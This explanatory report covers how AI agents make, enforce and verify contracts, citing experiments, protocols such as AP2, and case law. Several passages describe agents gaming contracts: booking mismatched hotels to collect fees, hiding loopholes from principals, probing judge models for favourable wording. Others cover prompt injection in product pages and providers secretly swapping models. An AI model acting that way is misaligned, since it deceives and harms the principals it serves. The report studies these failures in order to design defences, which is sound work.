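A contract that maximises the total surplus may still divide it very unequally, since a single proposer can keep all of it. The price of the part is then 50 if the buyer's agent makes the offer and 100 if the supplier's agent does. The weaker side is better protected if it has a good alternative. For example, if another customer would pay 65 for the same production slot, the supplier will refuse anything less. Wyse and colleagues built such inequality into their bargaining game by including some boards where one player can reach its goal alone and the other needs help.

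Agents can also agree to terms that hurt them. In Public Goods with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average payoff of 0.85, less than the 1 that each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's payoff varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Before accepting a contract, an agent should calculate its own payoff under the terms, including what happens if the other side defects and pays the fine, and compare it with the payoff from refusing.

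## Can the terms be written so that both agents mean the same thing?

Enforcement holds agents to the terms of a contract, even though those terms may not be what either principal wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues designed a system that blocks any action an agent cannot prove to be within its contract. They describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could book a family a flight that lands on 12 May and a hotel for the nights of 5 to 7 May. The bookings satisfy every clause, so the agent collects its fee even though the family can't use the hotel booking. Reliable enforcement makes this worse, because the family can't withhold the payment.

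Such gaps are easy to miss. Ciliberto and colleagues' main example is a contract for a three-night trip with a budget of €2,000, a minimum hotel rating and a visa. Written out in logic, its goal is a granted visa and, for each of the three nights, a booking at some hotel. No clause names a town or requires the same hotel each night, so the travel agency's agent could book three different hotels and still collect the €300 fee. Similarly, if the buyer's agent orders a steel part 40 mm wide and forgets to specify the thread, a part that doesn't fit the machine still meets the terms, and the buyer has paid 70 for a part it can't use.

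### Why no contract covers everything

A complete contract would specify what each party must do and what it receives in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why real contracts almost never do this. Nobody can think of every situation, and clauses for unlikely ones may cost more to write and enforce than they are worth. Some facts are useless in a contract because no court could verify them. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, either because they expect to know more later or because raising a point would reveal private information. For instance, a supplier's agent that knows the supplier's furnace is about to fail has a reason not to bring up late delivery.

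Even a one-line deal has gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. The order doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

People manage with incomplete contracts because the text is only part of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room with a person hired to do the same job. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. The person walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows a court might make her pay for the breakage, or her employer might fire her. Lawyers call an unwritten duty like avoiding the vase an implied term. Two people can sign an incomplete contract because both expect a neutral process to fill the gaps in a way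 they can roughly predict.

Language models are much better than that robot at working out what a contract leaves unwritten. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) took three real contracts, hid terms that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to pick the missing term from four options. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. Six models averaged 87% on another 119 commercial contracts. Two of the models had finished training before companies filed 112 of these contracts, so they could not have memorised those 112, and they did just as well.

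The models relied heavily on convention, however. On the 119 contracts, they were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden term matched the usual market or legal rule, but only 59.8% when it departed from it. An agent that has bargained for an unusual term should therefore write it out in full, because a model filling the gap will tend to supply the usual one.

An agent can also understand an unwritten term and ignore it. An agent told to maximise profit may know that the buyer wants a part that fits, and still ship a cheaper one that doesn't fit but meets the written terms. A person carrying boxes expects to pay for a vase they break, even if the contract doesn't mention it, but a program that releases payment when a box arrives has no implied terms.

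Drafting longer contracts takes agents very little effort, but Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the agents in their catering simulation left out contingency clauses, such as a price cut after a short delivery, unless the prompt suggested them. Adding these clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil.

### Coded and plain-English terms in a board game

Wyse and colleagues tested whether the form of the terms matters, using a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a 4 × 4 board from one corner to the opposite one, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the green goal square. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and failing to reach it earns nothing. The shortest route uses six of a player's 16 chips,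 so the best possible score is 70 each. The normalised joint reward is the players' combined score divided by 140.

Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, and can refuse when the time comes. The researchers used 80 boards: 20 on which both players could finish alone, 20 on which each needed two chips from the other, and 40 on which only one needed help. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against copies of themselves with instructions to be selfish. They played without a contract and with three kinds of contract:

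- **Coded trading:** the players agree which squares they will pay for on each other's behalf. A judge model turns the agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and software transfers the chips.
- **Natural-language trading:** the players negotiate the same thing, but their conversation serves as the contract. The judge model rereads it at every move to decide whether it covers that move.
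- **Coded points:** the players agree how many of their 20 finishing points they will give each other, and software transfers them.

In the table, "both gained" means that both players scored more than they could have without any dealings with each other:

| | Normalised joint reward | Both finished | Both gained, on unequal boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Coded trading | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |
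| Natural-language trading | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |
| Coded points | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |

On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 79% of the time with trading contracts written in code, 61% with no contract, and 46% with ones written in plain English.

Both kinds of trading contract covered about 2.6 squares per game on these boards, so Wyse and colleagues don't think the plain-English contracts were worse in themselves. The players needed four squares between them, so they still had to make further deals. They proposed 1.4 per game under plain-English contracts, compared with 3.0 under coded ones. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under plain-English contracts and 74% under coded ones. The models seem to have treated their conversation as settling more than it did.

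The judge model made only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved. This check could not reveal moves the model wrongly refused, but the similar coverage under both kinds of contract suggests there weren't many.

The coded contract also had the advantage that both players saw a short list of terms and had to confirm it, a step the natural-language version lacked. A plain-English summary that both players confirmed might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

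Spelling out the terms square by square can also expose mistakes. In one published negotiation, a player offered a red chip for the goal square, which is green, and nothing for a red square that the other player had to cross. The other player corrected both errors before signing.

On the unequal boards, coded trading raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player failed to see how a contract could open a better route, and settled for an even split. The stronger player could use its advantage more easily when the two bargained over points, and on 39% of the unequal boards only one player owed the other any points.

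The researchers also paired GPT-4.1 with the weaker Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and scored 51.5 on average, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With coded trading, Qwen scored 65.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 48.5, so enforcement helped even the model that had been breaking its promises.

These were small games between older models, and most models played each board only once per contract type. When GPT-4.1 played each board five times, the share of natural-language games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points. More importantly, both players see every square before they sign, so a list of squares can cover everything that matters. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may do worse where the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

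### How to fix the meaning, and how to game it

The simplest method is a form with fields such as part number, quantity and delivery date. Language models can fill in such forms reliably. In the catering simulation by Sajja and colleagues, a model converted 159 free-form agreements into structured terms, and a manual check found no errors. But two agents can agree on the entry in a field without agreeing on what the field means. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a booking field could mean either that a hotel issued a confirmation or that it is still holding the room. Similarly, a supplier's agent could mark a part as delivered when it leaves the factory. The agent can also save money by skimping on any quality that the form has no field for.

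Code goes further, because running the program determines what happens. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, Samuele Marro describes a project with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa in which agents negotiated contracts and then wrote them as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Marro hopes to move from two agents to a thousand, and from contracts to entire protocols for working together. Marro says enforcement by smart contract is impossible to undermine, but gives no figures for how often the code matched what the agents had agreed. This matters because the blockchain will also enforce any mistake an agent makes in translating the agreement into code.

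Publishing a contract's code also lets a dishonest party search it for flaws. For this reason, *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, describes the openness and permanence of smart contracts as weaknesses as well as strengths. In the best-known case, the DAO hack of 2016, an attacker drained money from an investment fund by using its code in a way its developers had not intended.

Some terms, such as whether a hotel suits a family, are hard to write as code. For these, the parties can name a judge model when they sign and agree to accept its verdict. Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses that do this for human contracts. The clause should specify the model's version, because a newer version would otherwise replace it, and the prompt. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes a study in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi gave a model 2,000 paraphrases of each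 of five legal questions and concluded that such judgments are highly sensitive to phrasing.

Even with the model and prompt fixed, a party can try to influence the verdict in several ways:

- **Tailored evidence.** Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to please the model. They suggest restricting the evidence the model sees and recording its first verdict, so that an agent can't keep asking until it gets the answer it wants.
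- **Splitting up the question.** *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models reach different verdicts when they apply a full set of rules than when they apply each rule separately. None of the remedies tried there was perfect. The contract should therefore also specify whether the judge reads all the terms together.
- **Testing in secret.** Both sides can run a draft through the judge model before signing, which Arbel and Hoffman expect to eliminate most accidental gaps. But an agent that tests thousands of imaginary disputes can look for wording that the judge will read in its favour, and keep quiet about it.

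A panel of AI judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. All six models that Arbel and Hoffman tested got the same five contracts wrong.

A verdict can also hide that the terms had two reasonable readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". A judge asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. The paper objects that the model's answer presented one reading as fact and pushed the others aside. A quick answer may be better than a full hearing when the part in dispute costs 70, but the parties to a large order would want to discover the ambiguity before they sign.

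Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using "formalizer agents" to draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and search for outcomes that obey the terms but that nobody wants. For the travel contract, such an agent could present a trip with mismatched dates and ask whether it is acceptable. They have not tested the idea, but it has the advantage of finding problems while they are still easy to fix, and it works with forms, code and judge models. Each side would need its own drafting agent, since an agent that finds a loophole in its principal's favour has little reason to point it out.

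### Changing or cancelling the deal

Suppose the buyer has paid the 70 and then discovers that it needs a part with a different thread. The change would cost the supplier 5. But the supplier is entitled to deliver the original part, and the buyer would have to pay another 70 to order the right one elsewhere, so the supplier can demand almost 70 for the change. This is the hold-up problem again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the second. If the first contract lets the buyer change the specification before production starts for a fee of 10, the supplier can't demand more than 10. If the agents use a smart contract, they need to include a way to make such changes when they write it.

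Cancellation also raises the question of who has the authority to cancel. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* gives this authority to the person owed the promise, anyone that person has named, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. With no policy in place, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promised action in 69% of runs after the right person had directly cancelled it. It acknowledged the cancellation but acted anyway a few turns later, apparently because it had lost track. When a colleague with no authority told the models to drop a promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When a bystander revived a cancelled promise, GPT-6.1 Sol went along with it in only 8% of runs, but the other five models each did so in at least 67%.

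A written policy on who may cancel a promise cut GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of unauthorised cancellations from 28% to 1%, counting both hints and direct requests, but did little for Qwen3.5-9B. Having Qwen3.5-9B keep its own list of open promises cut the rate at which it carried out cancelled ones from 67% to 6%. But without the policy, agents with a list recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. Combining the policy and the list worked best. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both, compared with 29% with neither.

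In a trade, the contract can take this decision away from the language model by accepting a cancellation only if it carries the buyer's digital signature. The contract also has to specify what happens to the money, such as how much of the 70 the supplier must return if the buyer cancels after the supplier has spent 20 on steel.

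## Who is bound when an agent agrees to terms?

Suppose the supplier's agent receives an order for one part at 70 with a valid digital signature. The signature alone does not show that the supplier can hold a company to the order. To find out, the supplier's agent has to trace the signature to a key, the key to an agent, the agent to a principal, and the principal to a grant of authority that covers this purchase. The buyer's agent has even more reason to trace the supplier's offer in the same way, because it pays first.

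### From a key to a company

Cryptography covers only part of this chain. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, point out that a blockchain can prove which key signed a transaction, but not that the key belongs to the finance chief of a particular company. Proving that takes ordinary records, such as a bank's identity check on the person and filings that connect the person to the company. They think the chain breaks most often between the person and the company. Email fraud that exploits this weakness causes over $2.9 billion a year in reported losses in the United States.

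The payment method often determines how much of the chain exists. A card payment can be traced to an account holder whom a bank has identified, but a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet may not be traceable to anyone.

Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs, which are records for individual agent instances. An ID could link to the principal's identity and to certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent can use and how much autonomy it has. They compare the link to the principal with a car's licence plate, and a trusted intermediary could hold the principal's name much as a vehicle registry does. In early 2025, they saw no system comparable to human logins for authenticating agents to each other. Every major cloud platform has since launched an identity system for agents, according to Fisher and McCormack, but these systems share no standard. An entry in a public registry such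 as ERC-8004 identifies an agent but not necessarily the company behind it.

### One purchase, signature by signature

Two specifications cover most of the chain for a purchase. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open protocol for communication between agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent proves that it may buy something and pay for it. AP2's signed grants of authority are called mandates. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

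Suppose the buyer's purchasing manager wants the agent to order the part without asking again:

1. The buyer's agent downloads the supplier's agent card, a file that the Agentic AI Foundation describes as stating who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the key's holder signed it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that this doesn't establish identity. An impostor could copy the card, change only the address for orders, and sign the copy with its own key. The buyer's agent therefore needs to know the supplier's key from a source it already trusts.

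2. The manager approves an "open" mandate on a screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model involved. It allows one part with a given part number, from either of two suppliers, for at most 75, within 48 hours. It also contains the public key of the agent that may use it. The signature shows that someone approved these limits for that agent, but not that the manager was entitled to spend the company's money.

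3. The supplier signs an offer of the part at 70. UCP (2026), a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires the buyer's software to check this signature before it shows the offer to a user. The supplier can no longer easily deny quoting 70. It may still have no steel.

4. The buyer's agent signs two "closed" mandates with its own key, one accepting the offer and one authorising the payment. Both contain a hash of the supplier's signed offer. Under UCP, the acceptance also includes the offer itself, so the buyer's signature covers the supplier's. These signatures show that the agent's key approved this exact order. They don't show that the agent chose well.

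5. The supplier checks that the mandate allows this part and this seller. The buyer's payment provider checks the price limit and releases the money. The supplier and its payment processor then return signed receipts, which show that they accepted the order and the payment. Nobody has delivered anything yet.

Someone also has to vouch for the manager's signature in step 2. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the manager a digital credential, which the manager can use to authorise many agents. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs on the manager's behalf, and the supplier trusts that company to have asked the manager. The second is simpler, but a supplier would have to decide separately whether to trust each agent provider.

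The chain grows longer if the buyer's agent hires a specialist agent to find the part. The current version of AP2 does not cover such handovers. In principle, the buyer's agent could sign a narrower grant for the specialist, say for at most 72, and the supplier's side would check every signature in the chain and apply the tightest limit. Fisher and McCormack raise the harder question of whether the combined effect of these delegated decisions still reflects what the principal wanted.

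### When the chain fails

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text hijack the model reading it. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

The damage from a stolen key depends on whose key it is. A thief who steals only the mandate can't use it, because closing it takes the agent's key. A thief with both can spend up to the mandate's limits until it expires. If the mandate allows 75 a week for ten weeks, the buyer could lose 750, or 300 if it also sets a total budget of 300. Stealing the manager's key or the agent provider's key is much worse, because the thief can then write new mandates with any limits.

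A compromised agent could also use a single-purchase mandate twice by ordering from both approved suppliers at the same time. AP2 forbids this, but a compromised agent can ignore the rule. Payment providers may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification does not require them to. If nobody compares the two payments, a mandate for 75 can cost the buyer up to 150. AP2 suggests keeping the agent's key behind ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing it. That should stop a hijacked model, but it would not stop a thief who has copied the key.

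If the agent exceeds its authority by accepting a price of 90, the payment provider sees that the limit is 75 and refuses to pay. The supplier never needs to see the limit, which helps the buyer, because a supplier that knew it could charge 75 would have little reason to offer 70. But some sellers process their own payments and would see the limit once the first payment goes through. A buyer that orders regularly should consider this when setting its limits.

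Manipulation within the limits is the hardest failure to catch. Suppose a supplier's product page contains hidden text that persuades the buyer's agent to choose an inferior part at 74. Every signature is valid and every check passes. AP2 caps the loss, but it gives the dishonest supplier strong evidence that the buyer approved the purchase. The buyer would need other evidence, such as a copy of the page its agent read, to show what happened.

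### Signatures that have to last for years

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

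The official assessments differ in tone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that a joint statement by the NSA and two other government bodies said recent AI advances present no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography.

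The published examples for both A2A and AP2 use ES256, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. Nobody has said publicly whether the new weaknesses affect it, but operators will eventually have to replace it because it isn't a post-quantum standard.

A method of forging signatures that appears in 2029 would hardly affect the sale of the part, because the supplier checks the order and the buyer pays today. But it could affect a ten-year warranty. If someone learns to forge signatures under the scheme in year four, a dishonest buyer could produce a "signed" warranty that the supplier never gave, or a dishonest supplier could disown a real one by calling it a forgery. The NSA calls this type of danger "trust now, exploit later", as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

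Agents can protect long-lived agreements by signing the same terms under two schemes based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. They can also record a hash of the signed terms with an independent timestamping service while the signature scheme is still secure. Someone who later broke the scheme could forge a signature but could not show that the forged document existed at the earlier date, provided that the hash function remains secure and the service's records remain reliable.

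Moving to a post-quantum scheme doesn't guarantee lasting security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used a model to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack didn't affect any production systems, but it is a good reason to build agents whose signature scheme can be swapped. The swap needs care because AP2 relies on the randomness in each supplier's signature to stop outsiders from guessing an order from its hash. If the new scheme always produces the same signature for the same message, the supplier has to add a random number, as the bidders did with their sealed bids.

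### Why the principal is the one to sue

US law has had rules for contracts between programs since 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule but requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person who would be bound. A buyer therefore can't escape a deal merely because no human read it. Whether a contract was formed, and on what terms, still depends on ordinary contract law.

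Section 9 of the same act attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Signed mandates are this kind of evidence, and Chan and colleagues similarly expect identity binding to help show that an agent entered into a contract for a particular principal. Because the statute accepts any evidence, a broken signature scheme does not necessarily defeat a claim, as bank records and delivery notes can still show who ordered the part. The statute also lets a buyer argue that an order signed with a stolen key was not its act, although the buyer may still bear the loss under its contract with its payment provider.

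The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The law attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. A model law has force only in countries that enact it.

None of these rules makes the AI agent itself a party, since it is not a legal entity and cannot own money or pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense.

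In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The customer, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, so the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

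The case was about a misleading claim rather than a contract that the chatbot had negotiated, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Still, under the same reasoning, if the supplier's agent wrongly tells the buyer that a part fits a certain machine, the supplier is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software.

Fisher and McCormack ask whether the entity behind an agent is the company that built it, the company that deployed it or the user who configured it, and say no precedent makes the answer easy. This seems too pessimistic as between the two sides of a trade, since the rules above generally bind whoever used the agent to make the deal. That party might then have a claim against the developer, the outcome of which would depend largely on their contract.

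The effect of limits on an agent's authority is less settled. When a human employee exceeds instructions, the employer is still bound if the employer's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee had authority. Suppose the buyer's agent has a limit of 75 but accepts a price of 90 in a plain message, before anyone has checked the payment mandate. A supplier that never saw the limit could try to argue that the buyer is bound for the same reason. The buyer can prevent the dispute by stating in its terms that no order binds it until the payment mandate clears.

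### When the agent makes a mistake

Suppose a fault makes the supplier's agent offer the part at 0.70 instead of 70, and the buyer's agent accepts within a second. The best-known case on such errors is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2017 a fault cut off its price data, and the exchange automatically sold some customers' holdings. B2C2's trading program took the other side of these trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

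A contract can fail if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it, but no human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority held that a program of this type does only what its programmer set it to do, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. He had included the extreme price as a fallback for when market data ran out. The court found that when he wrote the program, he neither knew that only a mistaken trader would accept that price nor meant to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge dissented, reasoning that any sensible trader who saw the prices would have realised at once that something was badly wrong.

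The majority's approach would probably protect the buyer of the part if the buyer's programmer had simply written "buy below 75", but would be less likely to do so if the programmer had written a routine to find misplaced decimal points.

The court's reasoning fits language-model agents poorly, because it relied on the programs being deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). A language-model agent might write in its log that a price of 0.70 must be an error and that it should accept quickly, even though no programmer had that thought. A court would have to decide whether the log counts as the buyer's knowledge. If it does, principals have a reason to keep fewer logs, and if it doesn't, they can profit from errors that their agents recognised.

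Under the article on unexpected actions in UNCITRAL's model law, the buyer cannot rely on the 0.70 offer if the supplier could not reasonably have expected its system to make it, and the buyer knew or should have known this. This test is more workable because "should have known" can be met without establishing what a programmer was thinking. It could also help against manipulation, since a supplier that plants hidden instructions to make an agent accept a bad deal knows that the buyer does not expect the result. The test is harder to apply to smaller errors, because an offer of 60 might be a mistake or a discount.

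### Keeping a record of the terms

The mandates record what the agent bought and what it paid, but the parties may still disagree about which legal terms applied. Legal Context Protocol, a website for the standard of the same name, lists enforcing terms and resolving disputes among the tasks that AP2 and UCP leave to others. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, launched the standard in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among the standard's founding contributors.

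Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* describes the core of the protocol as a file at a fixed web address, with one required field that points to a service's legal terms. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how a purchase works. The buyer's agent downloads the terms and compares their hash with the one quoted for the deal. If the hashes match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, and the hash is recorded with the payment. Each side keeps a copy of the text, so in a dispute either side can hash its copy again to show that those were the terms. The terms can also specify which country's law applies and who will settle disputes.

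A hash of the agreed terms is easy to record, and it prevents a supplier from quietly replacing a two-year warranty with a one-year warranty after the sale. But the text can't be recovered from the hash, so a buyer that loses its copy depends on the supplier's. The hash also doesn't show that the agent had authority to accept the terms, or that they are fair. An agent could, for example, accept a clause that sends every dispute to a city on the other side of the world. Most people don't read every clause before they pay, but an agent can, and its principal can tell it to reject certain ones.

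The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The association earns money from arbitration, so it benefits when agents' contracts provide for it, but the protocol is free to use and lets the parties choose another way to resolve disputes.

### Is it worth suing over 70?

Even with perfect evidence, the buyer has to decide whether a claim is worth bringing. Suppose the buyer has a 0.8 probability of winning back 70 and can't recover its own costs. The claim is worth 56 on average, so the buyer should drop it if pursuing it costs more than that. In that case, a supplier that can work this out has no reason to fear a lawsuit. No legal process could be worthwhile for the average payment of 5.5 cents that Jin and colleagues found in x402.

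Occasional lawsuits also do little to deter cheating. If one cheated buyer in five sues successfully, the condition pL ≥ 50 requires a loss of 250 per successful claim, far more than a refund of 70. Bundling claims helps, because a buyer whose supplier fails to deliver 100 parts can claim the full 7,000 in one set of proceedings.

Cheaper procedures would help too. The airline customer in *Moffatt* recovered C$812 through an online small-claims tribunal, but he was suing a well-known company in his own country, and the decision came more than a year after his flight. For small card purchases, the card network's dispute process is probably more useful than a court, and AP2's designers intend the mandates to serve as evidence in those disputes.

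The American Arbitration Association has launched an AI arbitrator, which could eventually bring costs down much further. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the arbitrator handles two-party construction cases in which documents are the only evidence. A dispute between two agents with complete signed records would suit that format well. But it is unclear how much automation the law permits. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes open questions under the century-old US federal arbitration statute.

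A buyer who wins a judgment against a foreign supplier will have trouble collecting until a court where the supplier has assets agrees to enforce it. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign awards. The buyer still has to find the supplier and its assets, and an anonymous wallet doesn't reveal who the supplier is or where its assets are.

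Speed also helps cheats. An agent can place thousands of orders before anyone notices that the first one hasn't arrived, and a ruling months later won't stop the rest. Short expiry dates and budgets in the mandates limit the loss much sooner than a court could. *Level 4* in the Legal Context Protocol's own documentation describes dispute resolution after a failure as uneconomic for large numbers of low-value deals, and suggests checking delivery before or around the time the money moves. For an order of 70,000 from an identifiable manufacturer, however, a threat to sue is credible, and more so with a signed record of the terms.

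## How can an agent prove which model or program it ran?

Suppose the contract for the machine part names a judge model, and the supplier gets the 70 if that model reads the laboratory report and answers "pass". If the supplier's company runs the model, the buyer's agent sees only the answer and cannot tell which model produced it, or whether any model did. The supplier's published trading program has the same weakness, because the supplier can run a different program from the one it published.

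### The exact claim

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as an equation:

**y = F(W, x, r).**

Here y is the output, x is the input, and W is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The seed r is a starting number from which the computer derives every random choice it makes while generating the output. F is the whole procedure, including the arithmetic precision and the rule for picking each token (a word or part of one). The provider has to publish a cryptographic commitment to W beforehand. Somebody else has to choose r, because otherwise the provider could try different seeds until the judge outputs "pass".

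A provider can save money by changing almost any part of this equation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the common ways. The provider can serve a smaller model or quantize the advertised one (store its weights with fewer bits). It can also drop the earlier parts of a long conversation, change the hidden instructions, skip some of the model's layers, cut the reasoning short, or return a stored answer to a similar question.

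Honest mistakes can do the same damage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on rough measures of tool use. At Anthropic, a bug that went unnoticed for weeks stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

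Safety auditors also want to know which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that an evaluation may no longer be valid if the developer has since modified the model.

Four methods are available:

| Method | What the checker trusts | Provider's extra computing | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip and its maker | About 3–15% | The expected hash |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography and the checking software | About 40–100 times the normal run | The cryptographic commitment |
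| Fingerprint or same-seed re-run | Its own re-run | Almost none | Weights and prompt, and sometimes the seed |
| Several runners and a referee | At least one honest runner | At least one more full run | Other runners that hold the weights and prompt |

### Attestation by hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs code its operator is not meant to read or alter. Many server processors have one, and so do NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs. An attestation is a signed report from this hardware saying which code it is running. A typical design works like this:

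1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the provider loads a program, the chip computes the program's hash. The program then hashes the model's weights as it loads them.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the protected area.
4. The buyer's agent sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the program's new public key and the random number, which rules out an old report.
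5. The buyer's agent checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.
6. The program signs each output with its own key, which ties the output to the report.

The weights stay secret, but the buyer has to know which hash to expect. Someone the buyer trusts must have examined the program and the model with that hash.

This method adds the least overhead of those that work for a closed model. Song cites a 2.9% throughput loss on an NVIDIA H100 when it handles 64 requests at once, and 15.4% when it handles one. The method doesn't work on every chip, and Song names Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as exceptions.

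The proof depends on the signing key staying secret, since anyone who extracts it can sign a report about a program that never ran. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this kind of hardware, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all of which put a small device between the processor and its memory. WireTap recovered an attestation key from an Intel server. TEE.fail did the same on machines with newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and also used stolen keys to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their products do not protect against physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's description of the H100 also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

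That exclusion is reasonable when the machine's owner is honest and the attackers are outsiders. In the buyer's trade, the supplier is the one who might cheat, and the machine may be in the supplier's own building. An attestation from a machine there is weak evidence if the supplier stands to gain much more than $1,000 from many such deals. It is stronger evidence if the machine belongs to a large cloud company that has no stake in the sale and doesn't let customers open its servers, though the buyer then needs evidence of where the machine is.

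### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always convince the checker, and a dishonest one has almost no chance of proving a false statement.

For example, an agent might want to prove that it knows a secret number x, which is 7. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. The agent has published h, the remainder of 2⁷, which is 13.

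1. The agent picks a random number k, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The agent computes s = k + cx = 4 + 21 = 25. Because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1, it can subtract multiples of 11 from the exponent, so it sends 3.
4. The checker tests whether 2ˢ equals 16 × hᶜ. The left side is 8. The right side is 16 × 13³, which also leaves 8.

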